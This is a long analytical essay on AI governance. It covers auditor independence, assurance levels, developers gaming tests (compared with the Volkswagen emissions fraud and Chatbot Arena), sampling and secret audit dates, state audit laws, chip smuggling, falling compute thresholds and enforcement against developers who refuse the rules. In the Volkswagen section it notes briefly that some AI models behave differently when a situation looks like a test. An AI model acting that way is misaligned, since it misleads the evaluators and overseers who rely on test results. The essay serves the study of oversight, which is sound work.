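An AI evaluator can depend on a developer even without taking its money. It needs access to the next model to continue its work, and the developer can refuse that access after a harsh report. A central fund would end the evaluator's dependence on fees, but the developer could still refuse access unless the law required it to admit whichever auditor the authority sends.

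Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, and that lead auditors own no shares in the company. They also want an oversight body that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. They mention that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the audited company, but they do not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits, so they have an interest in the market's growth, but the conflict of interest they describe affects their own employers.

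Some of Gujarat's remedies would be hard to apply to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and standard instruments, so a college could repeat a reading and show that the auditor was wrong. AI auditors have no accepted criteria that are as detailed, and two honest auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI. New auditors need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such settings.

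Repeating a random share of the auditor's work looks easier to copy. A second team could rerun one test in five on a preserved copy of the same model. If the team chose each test independently, it would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of ten invented results. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire their own external auditors, so without such a check their arrangement would have the main weakness of Gujarat's old system.

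### What the auditor may see

An independent auditor can still reach a misleading conclusion by examining the wrong thing. Heron's public version may refuse dangerous requests while an internal version has no filters and can operate the company's own software. Or the auditor may test Heron in March, before the developer gives it access to new tools in April. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about one part. They therefore want auditors to examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together.

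The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much an auditor can see and how much the audit's conclusion still depends on trusting the company.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment |
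| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to models' internals, sample logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
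| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the areas sampled are typical of the rest.

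Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The first two levels therefore suit companies that are sincere or merely careless. Auditing a developer that sets out to deceive its auditor requires at least AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical outsider would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

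AAL-2 would still make deception harder. Heron's developer might be able to hide a failed test from an AAL-1 auditor just by leaving it out of a summary. At AAL-2, the false account would also have to match computing records, sample logs and interviews with employees in several departments. Each additional person who has to know about the lie might report it.

Cost is a weak argument against deeper audits. Brundage and colleagues put an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $5 million in less than an hour.

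Secrecy is a better argument for limiting auditors' access, because each outsider with access to Heron's parameters could leak them or have their computer attacked by a thief. To reduce this risk, auditors can work on monitored devices or on the company's premises, as some already do in other industries. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator run tests while each side keeps its material hidden from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Limited access is sometimes enough. For example, METR reviewed an unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

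A developer can also misuse secrecy to hide a problem from an auditor. Financial auditors who cannot obtain the evidence they need must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The company would then gain less from refusing, if the auditor may publish those conclusions.

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work within a company for a long period. They can watch the company make decisions, and it cannot tidy up for them as it could for a two-week visit. This arrangement approaches AAL-3 only if the evaluators may examine whatever they choose. If the company decides which meetings and systems they can access, they may just see more of what it wants them to see.

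Long contact can also make an evaluator sympathetic to the company. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, which is much less contact than sharing an office with a developer's staff.

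### A test that the product could recognise

A company can cheat a test without influencing the tester, as Volkswagen did. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. The official test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

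In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and were not looking for fraud. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that met the legal emissions limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so the instruments and the road testing were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

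Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems explained the results, and it recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found excessive emissions. After more than a year of questions, Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 because regulators had made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

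About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Including buybacks and settlements, the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. For years the prospect of such losses had not deterred it, presumably because detection seemed unlikely while regulators kept testing cars in the same artificial conditions.

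Some AI models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, even if nobody designed them to, so good results in an obvious test may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Choosing which result to show

A developer can also make its results look better by testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which developers use in their advertising.

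The study found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and withdraw those that did badly. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available parameters had together received about 30%. A developer with more of this data can better adapt its models to what the site's voters like.

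Reporting only the best of many results inflates a score even when the versions tested are identical. Suppose 27 copies of one model are each scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 scores will, on average, be about 20 points above the model's true level. The exaggeration comes only from hiding the other 26 scores, since none of the scores is falsified.

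The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said they had openly allowed developers to test models before release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The best of Meta's 27 versions may also really have been better, since the versions were not identical. New votes after a release would gradually correct the part of its lead that came from luck.

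The Volkswagen case differs from this one in important ways. Volkswagen broke the law, and its cars changed their behaviour during the test. The developers used an option that Chatbot Arena, a private website, offered them, and their models did not have to recognise a test. Chatbot Arena also measures what people like, not whether a model is safe, so a high rank never gave anyone permission to sell a model.

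Meta's entry of Llama 4 in the public ranking comes closer to the Volkswagen case. The version it entered was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released for download. Meta had described the entered version as experimental, but the site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their policy. As with the cars, people could easily have assumed the result applied to the product they would get.

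The two problems need different remedies. Measuring cars on the road exposed Volkswagen because each car behaved differently there than in the official tests. Checking an AI model in ordinary use would not expose selective reporting, because the chosen model may behave the same everywhere. To notice missing results, an auditor needs a list of every test the developer runs, drawn up before the results are known. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists do in other fields.

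### How many cases, and on which day

Suppose that Heron can complete 50% of a large set of hacking tasks, but its developer reports 45%. An inspector who checks the figure on a sample has to allow for chance. For a rate p and a sample of n cases, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. The five-point misstatement exceeds the first margin but is well within the second. If the inspector draws the sample independently, chance also affects the inspector's own result, so the inspector would detect the misstatement about 89% of the time with 1,000 cases and only 17% with 100.

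A small sample can be even less informative about rare failures. If Heron gives no dangerous answers to 50 questions, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the same confidence level. After 1,000 questions without a failure, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated companies that exploit small samples and known audit dates. In each run, a company reported a figure 12 times and an auditor checked some of the reports. One simulated company exaggerated its figure by five points and cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100. Auditors who relied on the margin of error alone never caught it, however often they checked. When the auditor also flagged every sample below 500 cases, the company failed its first audit.

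The auditor needs at least 385 cases to bring the margin of error just below five percentage points for a rate near 50%. A minimum sample of that size would flag even an honest company that has only 300 genuine cases, so the auditor could ask for an explanation before treating the small sample as a breach.

Another simulated company knew which four of the 12 reports the auditor would check. It told the truth in those four, exaggerated in the other eight and was never caught. Burnat and Davidson then kept the number of checks public but the dates secret. In all 30 runs, the auditor caught a company that exaggerated in every report, on average by about the second or third report. It also caught, in every run, a company that told the truth only on the dates it guessed would be checked.

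Secret dates work less well against a company that rarely cheats. If four of 12 reports are checked at random and a check always exposes a false report, the chance of detection is about 33% for a company that files one false report and 58% for a company that files two.

| False reports | Chance that the auditor checks at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 97% |

If one false report is enough to get a dangerous model released, a one-in-three chance of detection may not deter the developer. The auditor would then have to check every report before a release and use random checks only for routine monitoring.

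Burnat and Davidson also tried a policy that checks every later report once the auditor has seen a suspicious gap. Against a company that exaggerated constantly, this policy left half as much misstatement in unchecked reports as checking every third report did. But a company that knew the dates of the initial checks could report accurately on those days and avoid suspicion. An auditor therefore needs to keep those dates secret as well as have the power to escalate.

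More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing an honest company, that company has about a 19% chance of failing at least one of four checks. The auditor can reduce false alarms by allowing a wider margin, but it then takes longer to catch real cheating. In one simulation, a company calculated its figure five ways in each round and reported the most flattering result. The auditor caught it after an average of 2.7 rounds with the normal margin and 4.2 with the wider one.

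All of these data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers so that each trick would work, and their simulated companies had no profits or penalties to weigh. The results support the logic of minimum samples and secret dates, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how often real companies cheat or how much these measures would help in practice.

The developer decides when a model is ready, so a test before release can hardly be a surprise. The auditor can still keep other things secret, such as the test questions, which version of the model it will examine and which days' logs it will request. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive text among the questions, so they can later check whether a model has learned from it.

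### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Among the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. How useful those audits are depends on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. The company normally chooses and pays unless a law gives those tasks to someone else. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. An auditor hired this way can have a financial interest in being rehired even if it owns no shares in the developer.

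A state could change this without employing many experts. It could accredit a group of auditors, let each developer reject one or two with a genuine conflict of interest, and assign auditors at random from the rest. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a state fund. The state would also hire a second team to repeat part of each audit and pay auditors a bonus for accuracy, since Gujarat's experience gives no reason to think random assignment alone would be enough.

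The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A firm that approved everything would risk a damaging public record. But a complaints system works only if someone notices a bad audit, and most outsiders never see the evidence behind an audit. Developers could also still choose and pay their own auditors.

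A 2025 version of SB 813, another California bill, would let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify that developers manage their risks properly. A certified developer would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This protection might be worth far more than the certificate costs, so certification could attract a company with no interest in safety.

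The same reward would give the company a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as plants in Gujarat shopped for auditors. The Attorney General could withdraw a lax organisation's designation, but might not discover that it was lax until a certified model had caused harm. Certification under the bill would also be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could decline to apply and lose only the legal protection.

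## Developers who refuse or hide

Audits and certificates work only on developers that take part. A developer that trains without a licence, or in secret, has no auditor to influence. Critics of licensing conclude that such rules bind only the companies that least need them. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), when GPT-4 was the model to beat. Their argument has four steps:

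1. Some developers that can build dangerous models reject the rules.
2. These developers can get chips, models and staff without a licence.
3. No authority will catch them in time.
4. Binding everyone else therefore brings little safety, or makes matters worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued against a ban on unlicensed state-of-the-art models, which is stricter than the American and European laws now in force. Their argument also applies to registers and audits, because a developer that would ignore a licence would ignore those too. But the argument holds only if its first three steps are true of the same developer. A hobbyist who rejects the rules may own no chips, and a company with 100,000 chips has trouble hiding them.

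### Capable developers outside the rules

Few organisations can train a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten firms in the United States can do so, and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some of these firms have fought particular rules by lawful means, as when Meta declined to sign the EU's code and xAI sued over Colorado's law. As far as the public record shows, no large American developer has said it will ignore California's SB 53.

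The more important cases are in China. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

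Moonshot doesn't have to reject the American rules to avoid them, because Kimi K2.5 falls far below their thresholds. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about malicious actors who ignore a licence. Nothing suggests that Moonshot is malicious, but a rule that leaves out a capable developer has the same gap whatever the developer's motives.

These developers are still behind. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's score. The lag in hacking ability seems longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek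 V4 Pro across a range of abilities in April and placed it about eight months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest frontier models.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That correction would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to seven or eight, close to CAISI's figure. Capable developers do exist outside the rules, and these estimates put them only about four to eight months behind the companies that the rules cover.

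### Models and staff without a licence

A developer that wants a capable model without a licence can download one. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A developer that starts from such a model needs no large training run. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, which is why the UK's AI Security Institute calls the risk from releasing dangerous models this way persistent and irreversible.

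Open release also weakens a licence's strongest sanction, the loss of customers. A company that gives its model away may have few paying customers to lose, and users keep their copies even if the authority shuts the company down.

Access to skilled staff is harder to assess. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the know-how was already widespread, since several organisations had published their entire code and training methods. The quality of the Chinese models supports their argument. But the leading companies keep their newest methods secret, and a developer that has to work in hiding can't recruit openly. It will also struggle to hire people who worry about safety or fear going to prison.

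### What chip smuggling shows

Chips are the hardest thing to get without permission. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. These restrictions are in effect a test of whether a government can keep a controlled good from determined buyers.

Researchers have made three main estimates of how many chips got through. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined a method based on chips missing from lawful supply chains with one based on the number of sellers inside China. Epoch converts all the figures into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

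| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The smuggling estimates are less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

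Epoch's median estimate would be about a third of China's computing power for AI, and roughly as much as xAI owned at the time. It excludes chips that Chinese developers rent in data centres abroad, a practice American rules generally allowed when Epoch published in April. In November, Trump acknowledged that two of his cabinet secretaries disagreed about how strictly to restrict this practice, El País (Uruguay) reported in *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed*.

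The largest in a series of American prosecutions concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the buyer, that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The company is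 not a defendant.

Greg Lui, who owns a California computer company, is charged with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In a smaller case, prosecutors charged four people with exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips through a front company, Janford Realtor (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

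| Case | Alleged start | Charges made public |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | October 2023 | March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | 2023 | End of September 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | 2023 | November 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Investigation opened in 2024 | None announced by 17 November 2026 |

Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company that prompted Nvidia's promise to verify where some of its chips are. In November, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation, 17 months after American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. The department counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration.

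These figures are too uncertain to give a reliable detection rate. Epoch's list of publicly alleged cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of its median estimate. If the true total is at the top of Epoch's range, the list covers only 18% of it, and if it is at the bottom, the list covers almost all of it. Megaspeed and the Super Micro case account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed compute. Leaving out Megaspeed, which faces no charges, lowers the 43% to 26%.

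Epoch also uses its own detection rate, with a median of about 25%, but this is an assumption based largely on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the rate is an input to the model, the model's results aren't evidence for it. The share that has come to light is probably between a fifth and a half, and it was discovered late. In each of the three charged cases, the charges came about two years or more after the alleged start, when many of the chips had allegedly long since arrived.

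Current penalties for smuggling semiconductor technology may not deter it. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced nearly $420 million in such penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026. The largest was $252 million against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment, or twice the value of the goods. If an authority catches a quarter of smugglers and takes twice the value of the goods from each, the expected penalty is half the value. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which leaves a margin of 50% to 100% before costs. Individuals also risk prison, which adds to the deterrent, though one defendant in a chip export case was sentenced to a year and a day in June 2026 (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

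Tighter rules also raised the reward for breaking them. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Smugglers then moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, the Financial Times found. The government has also sent mixed signals. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that prosecutors announced one smuggling case, Operation Gatekeeper, on the same day in December 2025 that Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

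All this supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but the smuggling record is much better evidence about developers abroad than about domestic ones. The buyers were in a country where selling these chips is legal and American police have no authority. A Californian company that wanted to defy a Californian licence would have to install and run smuggled chips at home, where the state can question its employees, landlords and utilities. Even abroad, the controls made chips more expensive and left buyers without the manufacturer's support. Nvidia says that makes a data centre built on smuggled chips unlikely to succeed, though it has an interest in saying so.

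### How a licence loses its hold

Kapoor and Narayanan's best point concerns time. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. If training a model with some dangerous ability takes C operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it takes

C / r^t

An ability might need 10^26 operations today, the threshold in California and New York. If that requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be 10^26 / 216, or about 5 × 10^23. The law would still cover the newest models but no longer cover this ability.

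The right value of r is uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan cite image recognition, where the compute needed to train a model of fixed quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Threefold is therefore close to the middle of the evidence, and sixfold is slightly beyond the fastest estimate.

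If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s three months.

| Yearly fall | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a three-month run | Time until the requirement drops below the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 | 150 | 1.3 years |

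Released models are consistent with a fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability, but they can't establish how fast it falls. Epoch's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about 28% of the computation of the original GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher, less than three years later. It also scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation, six months after Grok 4's release. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and the gap between two companies' models reflects differences in the companies' efficiency as well as progress over time. All these rates are based on benchmarks or on how well models predict text or recognise pictures, rather than on tests of dangerous abilities specifically.

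Ball and Ramakrishnan give a further reason why training computation is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. A threshold on training doesn't count what a model gains from thinking for longer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improves its answers by spending more computation when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

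A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would add developers to supervise. About five to ten American companies can afford a frontier system. Many more organisations can obtain 1,200 chips, and a university department might obtain 150. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would give regulators "at most" a few years before there were too many capable developers to police. The record of 2026 suggests that regulators would have only months in the case of an ability that somebody releases openly.

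### Large and small projects

Whether an authority can find a secret project in time depends mostly on the project's size. The figures below compare a run of 10^26 operations with one that reaches the same ability three years later, assuming the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. The chip prices are based on an order in the Lui indictment for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, assuming eight chips per server. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

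| What could reveal it | 10^26 operations, 32,000 chips | 4 × 10^24 operations, 1,200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | 45 megawatts, which needs a large grid connection | 1.7 megawatts, similar to many factories |
| Chip sales | About $1.1 billion, a sale that a supplier and its investors notice | About $42 million, one order among many |
| Cloud records | One of the provider's largest customers | An ordinary business customer |
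| Employees | Probably hundreds, with builders and suppliers besides | Perhaps a few dozen, whom the founder can choose |

Outsiders already know a good deal about large stocks of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes a public database of estimated sales and power use, based on company accounts and disclosures. Totals don't show who holds each chip, but comparing records can. The suspicion about Megaspeed rests partly on such a comparison. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. In another case that Epoch describes, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia.

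An authority that learns chips are missing still doesn't know what anyone trained on them. Inspections can also fail, if prosecutors are right about the replica servers. And a signal helps only if someone acts on it quickly. A training run lasts a few months, while the smuggling cases took years to reach court. To stop a run, an authority has to notice the building or the chip order, because the model will be finished before a criminal case is ready.

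Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that enforcement would demand "increasingly draconian surveillance measures". Their prediction is right for a project of 1,200 chips, and even more so for one of 150, because the authority would have to watch thousands of ordinary computer rooms. It is much less convincing for 32,000 chips, which a government could track through a handful of chip designers, cloud companies and grid operators. Most of the information it needs is already in commercial records. The claim that nobody will catch the offender in time is therefore weak for the newest abilities, though it is strong for those a few years old.

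Open refusal needs no detection, whatever the project's size, but New York's fine of $1,000 a day is too small to stop it.

### What the rule achieves if some escape it

Suppose that one capable developer does escape. How much safety is left depends on the kind of danger.

Rules that bind only law-abiding developers are still worth something, because those developers have accidents too. OpenAI tested its models and published its safety plans, and it had not asked for any of what happened at Hugging Face. The risk of accidents also adds up across developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a rule cuts that to 0.5% for those that obey. If nine obey, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls from 18% to 6%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever the developers' accidents are independent of each other.

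Misuse is different because an attacker can pick the most permissive model available. If nine developers refuse to help write an attack and the tenth has released an equally capable model without safeguards, the nine refusals achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion is nearly right here. The remaining value lies in the lag between closed and open models, which AISI describes as time for defenders with access to the strongest systems to repair weaknesses before everyone can exploit them. Six months is enough to patch a browser, but probably not the software in every hospital.

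A licence could also shorten the leading companies' lead over outsiders. If the companies have to stop training for three months and an outsider four months behind keeps working, the lead shrinks to one month. A delay that applies only to release does less damage, because the companies still have the stronger model and can let defenders use it. It may even slow the outsider, if the outsider learns from the leaders' published models. This is a reason to attach the waiting period to release, although a ban on unlicensed training offers more protection against accidents inside the companies.

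The worst case is that the refuser takes the lead. In the example of ten developers, the rule's whole benefit disappears if the one that escapes it comes to have a 14.5% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 2%. That could happen if the rule held back every careful competitor while the least careful one pulled ahead. It is less likely while chips are scarce. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so a developer cut off from American chips has few alternatives. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million worldwide. A rule that covered all the rest would reach about 86% of the world's total, but a training run of 10^26 operations needs less than 0.2% of that total.

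Relocation is the milder form of the same problem. A developer can move its headquarters in weeks, but New York's law covers models used in the state, so moving helps only a company that also gives up its customers there. The company would have to leave its data centres behind or rent them from abroad, and many of its staff might not follow. A country that offered power, chips and no rules could still attract a developer that cared more about building the model than about selling it in New York. How much a rule harms competitiveness depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework is almost no burden for a frontier company, whereas a long wait for permission to train might make it lose its lead.

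Kapoor and Narayanan add that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of applications run on one licensed model, a single flaw exposes them all, and a job applicant whom the model rejects may be turned down by every employer. A few companies would also gain power over what chatbots may say, and could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders. Having a variety of models does help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the July attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But expense was the main reason the frontier had already narrowed to a few companies without any licence. A licence confined to the largest training runs would add little to that concentration, though the criticism would be deserved if the threshold followed falling computation down to 1,200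 chips, because the licence would then add a great deal.

A rule that most developers obey also makes the others easier to find. Suppose a country has 100 large chip clusters, two of which house illegal projects. Without a register, an investigator who finds a cluster with no known purpose has little reason to suspect it, because secrecy is normal in business and only 2% of clusters are illegal. If 95 of the 98 lawful operators register, the investigator has only five unexplained clusters to visit, and each has a 40% chance of being illegal.

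### The CFC-11 breach

A breach of this kind has occurred under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying gases. Under the treaty and its later amendments, states agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. They reported that production had been close to zero since 2006.

Atmospheric measurements contradicted the reports. Scientists measure CFC-11 at remote stations around the world and can calculate new emissions because they know how fast the gas breaks down. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) found that the gas's concentration fell about half as fast after 2012, which implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The pattern of the measurements pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

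Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of additional emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Meanwhile, 18 Chinese foam makers had told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used the banned gas, which was cheaper and worked better than the substitutes.

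China's government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 average.

Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises were true of the foam makers. They ignored the rule, got the gas easily, and went undetected for about five years. But the treaty still helped. Because almost everyone else complied, the concentration of CFC-11 kept falling throughout the breach, though more slowly. Their compliance also made the breach visible. With lawful production near zero, a 13,000-tonne rise in emissions had no lawful explanation, whereas in 1985 it would have gone unnoticed among the emissions of lawful factories.

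AI training emits no gas that a station in another country could measure. The nearest equivalents are power use and chip purchases, which can reveal only large projects. Slow detection also matters more for AI. Ozone damage builds up over decades, so five years of cheating did limited harm, but a developer needs only one successful run, and if it publishes the result, no inspection can undo that. Ending the ozone cheating also depended on a government that was willing to act against factories on its territory once foreign scientists had embarrassed it, and that government would have had much less reason to act if it had owned the factories.

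## State programmes that are exempt or secret

A government that runs its own AI programme has to regulate itself. It can exempt the programme by law, so that the programme breaks no rule, or it can promise other states that it will limit the programme and then secretly break that promise. Legislators can read an exemption and narrow it. A secret breach is harder to deal with because someone has to discover it first, and most of the people who know about it work for the government committing it.

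### Exemptions written into the law

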